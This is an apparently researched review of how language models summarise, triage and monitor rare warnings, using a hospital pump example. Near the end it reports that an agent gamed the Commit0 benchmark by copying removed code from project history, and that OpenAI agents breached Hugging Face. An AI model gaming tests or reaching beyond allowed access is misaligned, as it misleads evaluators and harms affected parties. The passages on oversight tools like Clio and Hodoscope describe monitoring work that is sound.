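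A detector trained on past summaries will also learn to treat whatever they left out as unimportant. Clinicians write about the patient's illness and treatment, so they would seldom have mentioned a pump's battery, even if it had delayed a dose. From thousands of these summaries, the detector would learn that sentences about batteries don't belong, and it would rank the one about the silent alarm near the bottom. The reviewer would then get a list of hazards without the pump, and the detector would not flag the omission. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important. A hospital could add examples from its own investigations, where staff know in hindsight which sentence should have alerted them, but it would have few of these compared with 2.9 million ordinary sentences.

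The other detector does not try to learn what matters. With the method of Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, the user names a fact, and the software tests whether the summary depends on it. It changes that fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes according to a language model. For a summary S of T tokens, s₁ to s_T, the average log-probability given a source X is

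ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

and the test measures

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where X′ is the source with the fact changed. Suppose the source says that the alarm "stays silent", and the software changes this to "keeps sounding". If a 20-token summary includes the word "silent", the probability of that word might fall from 1/2 to 1/64. It would then take 6 bits to encode instead of 1, which comes to 0.25 bits per token over the whole summary. If the summary never mentions the alarm, Δ will be close to zero, which the method treats as a sign of an omission.

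Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair left out a chosen fact. With up to three changes to each fact, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 across four open models. The best comparison method scored 0.640. When they instead used changes that belonged to other facts, the score fell almost to chance, so the method responds to the right part of the source.

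It also responds to wording. If the software rephrases "stays silent" as "makes no sound", a summary that uses the word "silent" becomes less likely, even though the meaning is the same. With one change per fact, AUROC was between 0.713 and 0.779. It fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rephrasing, so much of the apparent accuracy came from matching words.

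A reviewer must already know about the silent alarm to check for it, so this method can't discover an unknown warning. It could be more useful for auditing a system. A hospital could choose 50 warnings from old reports, have its model summarise those reports, and use the method to estimate how many of the warnings the summaries left out. Because the method's accuracy is modest, somebody would still have to read many of the summaries.

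Comparing summaries by different models doesn't require naming a fact in advance. Lee and colleagues had two models summarise each filing. A third process then checked the differences between the summaries against the source and picked the better summary. This reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 19.5%. But if both summaries leave out the pump, there is no difference to check.

### How much does the compression objective explain?

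Any short summary loses some information, however the model was trained. In one test, Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 measurements into about 3,000 characters. Even at 15 characters per measurement, only 200 of them, or a tenth, would fit. Claude then answered eight of 20 questions correctly, more than that limit would allow, but this was probably a fluke, because the same model answered none correctly in a follow-up with much milder shortening. Length may also explain some of the loss in the legal cases. For the longest files, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800.

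But models allowed the same length keep very different amounts of information. When Zahn and Chana only halved the length of the text, Claude Opus could still answer 80% of their questions, while GPT-5.4 could answer none. The difference must come from how the two models summarise.

A fact's position in the text seems to matter less than people often suppose. Zahn and Chana cite a finding by Liu and colleagues (2024) that models use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle, but they saw no such dip with their own tidy facts. In the legal cases, settlements usually came near the end, where models should have done well, yet the scores were among the lowest. Dou and colleagues trimmed the ends of documents when a file was too long, so some models may never have received those passages. That can't explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens.

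Instructions have a larger effect, though not always the intended one. When Lee and colleagues asked for the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point, summaries of about the same length changed the judgement for 21.2% of filings instead of 31.5%. After subtracting the 7.0% that changed on a second reading, the new instruction reduced the changes due to summarising by about two-fifths. By contrast, PsyPost reports that models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise when told to avoid inaccuracies. A model may be better able to follow a description of what to keep than a general request for care. But the legal models had a description of every checklist item and still omitted most settlement details.

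That leaves what models have learned to treat as important, which the compression objective could influence in two opposing ways. First, pretraining rewards close attention to rare details in the prompt, because a document that mentions the P-40 pump once is quite likely to mention it again. A model that can copy the name from earlier in the text might save 10 bits each time. This probably helps explain why models are so good at looking things up.

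Pretraining also teaches a model to write summaries like those people usually write, and a typical summary of a report on delayed treatment doesn't mention a battery. A system that always picks the most probable words would exaggerate this tendency, just as it can hide a stored fact. Its summaries would never mention the alarm, even if 30% of human writers would have included it.

Keeping the most surprising text does not solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues also tested LLMLingua, a program that shortens a text by deleting the tokens that a language model finds easiest to predict. At the same length as the other summaries, its shortened texts changed the judgement for 49.8% of filings. Some of these changes may be due to the broken sentences it produces. But like likelihood filters for training data, the program also can't reliably separate a rare warning from noise.

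Later training on human ratings could also lead a model to omit rare warnings, because people may like short, confident summaries. None of these studies separates that effect from the effect of pretraining. Researchers could do so by writing two versions of an incident report that differ in only one sentence. The first version would describe a fault that thousands of web pages discuss, and the second would describe an equally dangerous fault that appears on one page. They could then ask a model to list the hazards in each report, before and after its chatbot training, and count how often it included each fault. If the model omitted the rare fault more often even before chatbot training, with plenty of room in the list, pretraining would be the likely cause.

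## Can a model pick out the few serious cases among thousands of incident reports?

A model can pick out most of the serious reports when they resemble cases people have already labelled. In the largest recent study, a model ranked about 20,000 hospital reports and put 77% of the most severe ones in its top 200. There is much less evidence about hazards that no label describes, and the pump's silent alarm could easily be one of them.

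Judging each report separately avoids one weakness of summaries, which can leave out a serious report for lack of space. But serious reports are so rare that the usual ways of training and scoring a model can favor one that misses them.

### Nearly perfect accuracy with nothing found

The hospital reviewer has 10,000 reports, ten of them serious. A program that flags nothing is right about the other 9,990, so it is 99.9% accurate.

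Suppose instead that a model flags 90% of the serious reports (its detection rate) and 1% of the ordinary ones. It finds nine serious reports and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly one flag in twelve is right. Its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than that of the program that does nothing. But it cuts the reviewer's reading from 10,000 reports to about 109, while missing one serious case.

The false alarm rate matters so much because there are 999 ordinary reports for every serious one. Halving it to 0.5% would increase the share of flags that are correct from about one in twelve to about one in seven. Raising the detection rate to 100% instead would increase that share only to about one in eleven.

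Tests with equal numbers of each kind of report hide this problem. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System sort reports into 18 categories of very unequal size. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on these reports after balancing the data so that half belonged to the category in question. This suited their purpose of comparing different accounts of the same incidents. But a model that detects 90% of serious cases and wrongly flags 10% of other reports would look good on such a test, because nine in ten of its flags would be correct. On the reviewer's reports, the same model would raise 999 false alarms to find nine serious cases.

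### Weights, thresholds and costs

Average loss is somewhat more sensitive to rare cases than accuracy is. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports are serious, and a model gives every report a 0.1% probability of being serious. Encoding the right label takes about 10 bits for each serious report and 0.0014 bits for each ordinary one, or about 114 bits in total. The serious reports account for about 100 of those bits, so the model can lower its loss by learning to recognise them.

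The possible gain is small, however, at about 0.011 bits per report. If the same model also had to learn which of two equally busy departments each report came from, it could save up to 1 bit per report, or 10,000 bits in total. A model with limited capacity would therefore save more bits by learning the departments.

Class weights multiply the loss on rare cases. If ten of 10,000 reports are serious, a weight of 999 on each makes the ten count as much as the other 9,990 together. A model that couldn't tell serious reports from the rest would then give every report a 50% probability of being serious.

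The developer also has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the model flags a report. Suppose an unweighted model gives the pump report a 2% chance of being serious. That is 20 times the average, but a threshold of 50% would still discard it. If missing a serious report is as bad as C false alarms, the best rule is to flag a report when its probability p satisfies

p > 1/(1 + C)

With C at 200, the threshold is about 0.5%, and the model flags the pump report. For an ideal model, a class weight of 200 with a threshold of 50% flags the same reports, because the weight multiplies the odds by 200. For a model with limited capacity, class weights can also change what it learns, which moving the threshold after training can't do.

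Developers can use the same penalties to compare finished systems. In this table, the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 200 or 1,000 for a miss.

| System | Serious reports found | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 200 | Cost if a miss counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 99.0% | 300 | 1,100 |
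| 100% detection, 10% false alarms | 10 | 999 | 90.0% | 999 | 999 |

Ranking the three systems by accuracy reverses the order in the last column. Someone at the hospital has to decide how bad it is to miss a serious case, because that can't be determined from the reports.

In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show how the threshold affects the triage of real reports. They tested BlueBERT, a small medical language model, on 115 radiotherapy reports from an international collection, 39 of them high-severity. When the model flagged 20% of the reports, it found 18 of the 39 (46%) and raised 5 false alarms. When it flagged half of the reports, it found 31 (79%) and raised 27 false alarms.

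A third of those reports were severe, which made the task far easier than the reviewer's. At the same error rates, the stricter setting would find four or five of the ten serious cases in 10,000 reports and raise about 660 false alarms. The looser one would find eight and raise about 3,550.

### A hundred thousand hospital reports

The strongest evidence from tests where serious cases are realistically rare comes from Canada. Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, used 101,239 reports that staff in one health system filed between 2017 and 2025. Only 1,037, about 1%, were high-severity, meaning they involved substantial harm to a patient. The researchers set aside a fifth of the reports for testing, about 20,000, of which about 207 were high-severity.

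They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was a classifier that sorted reports into four severity categories, with extra weight on the rare categories. The other learned to rank reports by comparing them with each other, and was rewarded for putting the more severe ones higher. The table compares both with the severity ratings staff chose when filing the reports.

| Ordered by | Share of all severe reports found in the top 200 | Share of the top 200 that were severe |
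|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 77% | 81% |
| Classifier | 63% | 65% |
| Staff's own ratings | 21% | 24% |

A reviewer who read only the 1% of reports that the ranking model placed highest would see roughly 160 severe reports and miss just under 50. Even a perfect ranking would have found only about 97% of the severe reports, because there were slightly more than 200 of them and the reviewer would read fewer reports than that. The model still performed well when the researchers trained it on older reports and tested it on the most recent ones.

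Staff ratings are an easy standard to beat. Patient safety specialists normally screen the reports, but the study can't compare the model with them because their decisions helped determine the labels. A committee had reviewed only the 2,675 reports that specialists sent to it, and Chen and colleagues counted the other 98,564 as not severe. If the specialists overlooked a severe report, the test treated missing it as correct and flagging it as a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that experts review a sample of the reports that specialists did not send to the committee.

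Human labels can be wrong fairly often. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* examined 388 incidents with injectable medicines that staff had filed as "no harm" and found that 107 of the reports (28%) described physical or psychological harm. The reporters chose these labels themselves, so a committee's labels should be more accurate.

The pump report would probably rank low even if every label were right. The Canadian labels mostly reflect how much harm a patient suffered, and this patient suffered only a delay, but the same fault could do more harm to the next patient. A hospital that wants a model to find such reports would have to label them by the harm that could have happened.

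### How models compare with people elsewhere

Beidler and colleagues compared models with people more directly. In an earlier study, 26 employees of a radiotherapy department had rated the severity of 59 reports, which researchers had edited for clarity. The employees' ratings had an AUROC of 0.81 when measured against a committee's verdict. Two versions of BlueBERT scored 0.74 and 0.76, and a much simpler program based on word counts scored 0.85. With so few reports, these differences may be due to chance. The employees also agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well anyone can score.

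A model that works in one hospital may fail elsewhere. BlueBERT scored 0.81 on new reports from the hospital where it was trained but 0.56 on the international collection, barely better than guessing. The word-counting program fell from 0.82 to 0.42. Further training on a few hundred of the international reports raised BlueBERT's score to 0.78.

Other studies give an overall score but no separate figure for rare, serious cases. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with pharmacists in 192 of 200 Swedish incident reports on whether there was a medication error. Its accuracy fell to 76.5% when it had to name the type of error. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the human factors behind aviation accidents. Its answers were at least partly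 right 88% of the time and exactly right 18%.

For drug side effects, the task is often to judge whether the drug caused the harm. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) notes that the FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025. It cites a study by Heckmann and colleagues in which the best combination of biomedical model and instructions reached 63.3% agreement on that judgement.

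Test scores can also be too high because the text includes facts that nobody knew at first. Ihshaish and colleagues trained classifiers on 5,792 repairs to predict which part of a cockpit display a repair shop would replace. F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, were 0.46 higher with the technician's later diagnosis than with the customer's first complaint. Changing the model made much less difference. A test of triage should therefore use each report as it stood when the reviewer would have seen it. Beidler's main dataset doesn't fully meet this standard, because staff could add to a report as they learned more.

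### Wrong altitudes behind good scores

One error in a message can also have much worse consequences than another. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines this in air traffic control. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, the team was led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and presented the work in October at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

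Eight models had to extract details from 500 real radio instructions, such as the aircraft's callsign, its altitude, the runway and any condition, such as "after passing RIVER". The usual F1 score counts every detail equally, but the researchers weighted each kind of detail, largely by how dangerous 40 air traffic controllers thought an error would be. Callsigns, altitudes and runways had a weight of 1, headings 0.8, conditions 0.5 and radio frequencies 0.4.

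They then combined the details so that getting the easy ones right could not make up for a dangerous mistake:

score = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight of detail i, and mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. ε is set at 0.00001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose an instruction contains a callsign, a heading, a frequency and a control tower's name, and that the name has a weight of 0.2. A model that misses only the heading would get 0.67 on a weighted average but 0.02 on this score. A model that misses only the frequency would get 0.83 on the average and 0.15 on this score.

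GPT-5.4 did best without examples or extra rules in its prompt, scoring 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the new score. Some individual outputs were much worse than their F1 scores indicated. For an instruction to climb, Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the callsign, so its output didn't identify which aircraft should climb. That output scored 0.889 on F1 and 0.01 on the new score.

The gap between the averages does not prove that models are especially bad at dangerous details, because a score that falls sharply after one mistake will be lower than one that gives partial credit, whichever detail is wrong. When the researchers gave every detail the same weight, GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, at 0.530. When they made conditions optional, it rose to 0.713. Of the parts of instructions on which models scored below 0.1, half involved a missed condition, 16% involved a runway and 15% involved an altitude.

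Missed conditions are worrying for the same reason as the caveats that summaries drop. A good reason to prefer the new score to F1 is that it correlated more strongly with controllers' own ratings of 200 outputs (0.68 compared with 0.44).

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with a loss that gives some tokens more weight:

L = Σ αᵢℓᵢ / Σ αᵢ

In this formula, ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on token i and αᵢ is its weight, which is highest for altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns. If all the weights were equal, this would be the usual average loss. Ordinary training raised the model's score from 0.109 to 0.515, and weighted training raised it to 0.686. Weighted training also gave a higher F1 (0.772 versus 0.700), so it did not reduce general accuracy. Some of the advantage may come from longer training, since the weighted version was trained for three passes over the data and the ordinary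 one for two.

Weighted training did not close the gap, and the model still got something wrong in about 42% of instructions. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 0.707 without any training when given a prompt with rules and examples, so clear instructions may help as much as a better loss function.

In a second test, models judged whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly. After weighted training, three small models were right 93–95% of the time but still underestimated the danger in 6–8% of cases. Seven in ten test examples contained a mistake, far more than in real traffic, so these figures don't show how many false alarms a system in real use would raise.

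### Hazards that no category describes

Weights and thresholds help with dangers that are rare but known. A hospital that has had only three alarms fail to sound can still add "alarm failure" to its categories, give those reports extra weight and borrow examples from elsewhere. It can't do this for a hazard nobody has thought of. A model would probably file the first report of such a hazard under a familiar heading, such as "delayed treatment".

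Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by giving models cases that don't fit the available categories. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether hospitals in Minnesota would have to report an incident to the state, which lists 29 kinds of reportable event. A model wrote the 5,074 test cases, based on real Japanese incident reports. In 257 of them, the facts were clear but the rules didn't cover the case or contradicted each other, so the right answer was "uncertain". The table gives five of the models' results in per cent.

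| Model | Correct on all cases | Correct on ambiguous cases | Ambiguous cases called "reportable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3 | 65.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 66.5 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3 | 56.8 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 7.8 | 72.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.3 | 0.0 | 98.4 |

Ambiguous cases make up only 5% of the total, so GPT-5 could get nearly all of them wrong and still score 90%. Most of the errors were at least cautious. If a model calls an unclear case reportable, somebody will probably read it, though they won't learn that the rules have a gap. GPT-5.5 also did much better than GPT-5.

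These cases are still easier than a truly new hazard because the models could choose "uncertain" from a list of answers, and all 257 cases came from 11 patterns of ambiguity. Two safety experts checked 30 of the cases and agreed that they were ambiguous, but Han and colleagues did not measure how well experts would do on the task.

Models that have seen no labelled examples do poorly on leftover categories such as "Unknown". *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune* (2026) tested models on records of violent attacks. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95 on bombings, the most common type, but three models given no labelled examples scored only 0.03–0.09 on attacks that human coders had labelled "Unknown". Models trained on labelled examples scored 0.61–0.65. Training evidently taught them how people had used the category, but a new kind of hazard may look nothing like the cases previously put there.

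A leftover category can also mix new hazards with irrelevant reports. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 AI incidents into 20 categories or mark them "out of scope". That label correctly covers a biased hiring tool, which isn't a security flaw in a language model. But a new kind of flaw that fits none of the 20 categories could get the same label, and people would find it only by reading the out-of-scope reports.

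AI incidents are especially hard to sort because there is no settled list of categories. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the public AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their software uses a language model to search for incidents that fit a precise question, and also keeps those that fit only part of it. Many partial matches suggest that the question is too narrow. A search for silent pump alarms might turn up a silent ventilator alarm, but only if somebody first asks about alarms. The researchers also warn that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow, diffuse ones, so some hazards may never reach the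 model.

### Testing with planted cases

The ten real serious reports are too few to measure a detection rate well. Even if the model found all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The reviewer also doesn't know how many serious reports there are. If the model missed one, a random check of 300 unflagged reports would have a 3% chance of including it.

A hospital can get around this by planting serious reports among the real ones and counting how many the model flags. If the model misses a share m of such cases, the chance that it misses none of n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

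(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 planted cases with no misses, m is 4.9%. The approximation 3/n gives 5%. With ten serious reports in every batch, a 5% miss rate would lose one every two batches on average. One miss among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%. The hospital would need 299 planted cases with no misses to bring the limit down to 1%.

Planted cases also help estimate how many real ones the model missed. If it flags 54 of the 60 planted cases, its detection rate is about 90%. If the reviewer also confirms nine real serious reports among its flags, there were probably about ten real ones in total.

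These calculations assume that the planted cases are independent and resemble the real ones. If the 60 cover three hazards with 20 cases each, the miss rate for any one hazard could still be as high as about 14% even if the model catches every case. The hospital would learn little more from twenty rewordings of one pump report than from a single case. The planted reports should also be as messy as real ones and contain only what staff would have known at the time of filing. Safety experts found Han and colleagues' cases realistic, but the researchers warn that real reports can be much more disordered.

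To test whether the model flags hazards that no category describes, the hospital could remove "device faults" from the model's list of categories and then plant 60 reports of device faults. The test would still cover only faults that somebody had already noticed, and the model's training data may have described many of them.

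## What follows for overseers who rely on models to surface warnings?

Overseers can gain a lot by having models read what people have no time to read, as long as a warning the models miss can still reach someone another way. A second model is a weak backup because models tend to make the same mistakes. Which mistakes matter most depends on the model's task.

### Four tasks and how each can fail

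| Task | Example from the hospital | What it depends on | How the warning gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a precedent | Has a silent pump alarm hurt anyone before? | Stored knowledge or a search | The model doesn't recall the old notice, and nobody searches for it |
| Summarising a file | List the hazards in these reports | Reading | The list leaves out the sentence about the battery |
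| Triage | Which reports should a person read? | A threshold | The report scores too low because the patient suffered only a delay |
| Asking what everyone has overlooked | What should worry us that isn't on any list? | All of these | Any of the above |

Only the first task depends directly on which facts the compression objective led the model to store. It is also most at risk if the hospital uses a pruned or quantised model, and it benefits most from a search.

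The last task is the hardest. To bring up the silent alarm unprompted, a model has to identify the sentence, connect it with a danger to other patients, and rank it high enough to mention. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will succeed at all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The reviewer could do better by having the model list every device fault in the reports, searching the archive for each one, and then deciding for themselves which faults matter.

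### Tools that look for patterns

AI companies have far more text to review than any hospital. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A model writes a short description of each conversation, and software groups similar descriptions. A model then reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title, so analysts can browse the titles instead of the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

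Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, it turned up many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the coordination between the accounts did.

A rare danger is the opposite case, because it is fully visible in one conversation and forms no pattern across many. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds only what many conversations have in common, so it is little help for spotting an isolated case of serious misuse. They add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

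The grouping itself hides rare cases. Suppose similar software sorted the 10,000 hospital reports into 100 groups of 100. The pump report would probably end up in a group about delayed treatment. If the model read 20 reports from that group before choosing a title, it would have a one in five chance of reading the pump report. Even if it did, the title would still describe what most of the 20 had in common.

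More recent tools examine AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using other software. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others. On Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed, the model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for browsing the project's history, where it found the removed code and copied it. After the test's maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

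In three such investigations, a person following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case of cheating within about four actions on average. Reading in random order would take 6 to 23 times as long. A model helped less when nobody had described the problem to it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on another test, the model called the action routine and recognised the problem only after reading a report of it.

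Hodoscope also needs a pattern, though a smaller one. In one investigation, 79 of 4,006 actions (2%) involved the suspicious command, enough to form a visible cluster. The silent alarm appears in one report out of 10,000, so it is about 200 times rarer. A hospital could compare reports about one make of pump with reports about all the others, but a fault would stand out only after several people had reported it.

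In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) argues that having a language model read everything that agents do at a large company costs too much, so tools that rely on this often read only a sample. Taxi uses cheaper methods to group the individual steps of each agent's work, and keeps the full text of every step in a searchable database. A hospital could copy this by grouping sentences instead of whole reports. The sentence about the pump would then appear near other sentences about batteries and alarms, where someone investigating equipment faults might see it.

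The categories also need updating, because Dar warns that old ones can distort the view of new data. Taxi can leave a step unassigned when no rule matches it, and these unassigned steps seem a sensible place to look for something new.

Cost is a weaker reason for a hospital not to have a model read every incident report. At Clio's price per conversation, 10,000 reports would cost about $5. Even if incident reports cost 100 times as much to process, a regulator could afford the $500.

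Anthropic also has a monitor that looks for individual cases. It summarises interactions and flags potential harms for people to review, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Anthropic gives it a description of known harms and instructs it to also flag overtly harmful use that the description doesn't quite cover. This is closer to what the hospital reviewer needs, but a remark about a battery isn't overtly harmful, and a summary might leave it out before the model decides what to flag.

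This kind of oversight is growing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring, which examines activity after it happens, to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

### Incidents that nobody reports

A model can't surface a warning that nobody wrote down. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes how easily warnings from AI incidents could go unrecorded. In one recent case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the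 industry.

The public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. If a developer discovers a new kind of failure and keeps the details to itself, outside overseers have no document to give a model.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an AI incident, although it notes that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025.

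Collecting near misses would also make rare dangers easier for a model to find. Suppose a patient is seriously harmed one in every 20 times the alarm fails to sound. For every 20 failures, a system that collects only cases of serious harm would get one report, while a system that includes near misses would get 20. A tool like Clio would probably overlook the one report, but might group the 20 together.

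Public collections have a different bias, toward errors that people notice. The AI Incident Database, whose numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026, links each incident to reports such as news stories. One recent entry concerns an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. It reportedly added a false claim about using psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. The patient could object to that claim, but if the scribe had left out an allergy, there might have been no complaint and no news story. There is little public information about how the database's editors use models, but a model that searches the collection will mostly find errors that someone noticed.

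### Checking for what isn't there

Omissions are more common than hallucinations in some kinds of AI-written medical text. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 25 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro had omissions and two had hallucinations. Two clinicians checked the findings of an omission detector built by Lin and colleagues, and both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of 25 AI-written summaries.

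An omission, unlike a false statement, gives a checker nothing to look up. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this affects models that check other models' work. They made flawed copies of accurate notes from medical consultations, removing one fact in 293 copies and adding or changing something in 202. A "judge" model then scored both the flawed and the accurate versions by comparing each with the transcript of the consultation.

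The eight versions of the judge tested ranked the flawed note below the accurate one 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or a change, but 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

In real use, a judge sees a single note with no accurate version to compare it with. The judge that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes made little difference. These judges answered without thinking first. One based on a different model family did somewhat better, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones.

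It helped more to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note included each one. This replaces the vague question "is anything missing?" with many specific ones. One version found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so even it missed more than six in ten of the notes with omissions.

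This method suits rare warnings because the model can list the silent alarm without first classifying it as important. But it works best when the note is supposed to include nearly everything. A one-page list of hazards from 10,000 reports will leave out almost every fact in them, so the checker also has to judge which omissions matter.

Fox and colleagues found that models are inconsistent at grading the importance of details. When two models graded the same details without guidance, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66. For the hospital, the guide could include a rule to grade a fault by the harm it might do next time.

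People miss many errors of all kinds, but they don't seem to have the same particular difficulty noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with deliberate mistakes. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

### What doctors caught in discharge papers

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, shows that the kind of error makes a big difference even when the error is visible. In a trial in a children's emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge papers from standard templates. For the other group, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft for a doctor to check. The analysis covered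 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 claims that the patient's record didn't support, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the patient will probably notice a claim about something that never happened, but a wrong expansion can look plausible.

The consequences in this trial were mild. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records for physicians, and families understood both kinds of discharge paper about equally well. The trial also covered only one department. Still, doctors edited 83% of the drafts and left 16 wrong expansions in place, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how well someone has checked a document.

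Both of these errors leave text in the draft that a doctor can question. The figures therefore don't measure how many omissions the doctors would have caught, and a doctor checking a draft has even less evidence of an error when a fact is missing.

### Will a second model catch what the first one missed?

If people and models both miss things, it seems natural to add another model. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of serious reports. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same report only 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a share m of the reports and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

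m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each model misses 10% of serious reports (m) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.8, both models miss 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09, or 8.2%, of those reports. Out of every 100 serious reports, the first model misses ten, and the second finds fewer than two of those ten, compared with nine if their mistakes were independent.

There is good evidence that models make correlated mistakes, although it doesn't come from the task of surfacing warnings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74–0.82. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, two readers who each miss 10% of warnings would both miss the same 2.8%.

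These figures are only a rough guide to missed warnings. Some events surprise everyone, which makes forecasters' errors look alike even when their reasoning differs. The human figure also comes from other research. The models were fairly old, though newer ones won't necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, as did pairs with shared characteristics.

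Models may also make the same mistakes about rare warnings because developers train most of them on much of the same web text, where working alarms are common and silent ones are rare. Two models from different companies might therefore both treat the pump sentence as a minor detail, and asking a third might not help much either.

How an overseer combines the models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

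A right answer that only one model gives can be very useful in triage, where a person can read any report a model flags, but it is little use in a legal quiz, where nobody knows which model to believe. A hospital that uses several models should therefore act on any single flag rather than wait for a majority, because a majority rule would tend to discard the warnings that only one model notices.

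Adding a second model brings more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 ordinary reports, acting on either one's flags gives about 199 false alarms when their mistakes are independent, compared with 100 for one model. If false alarms also have a correlation of 0.8, the total is only about 120. In both cases, the second model adds about 110 false alarms for each extra serious report it finds, but a highly correlated model finds fewer extra reports.

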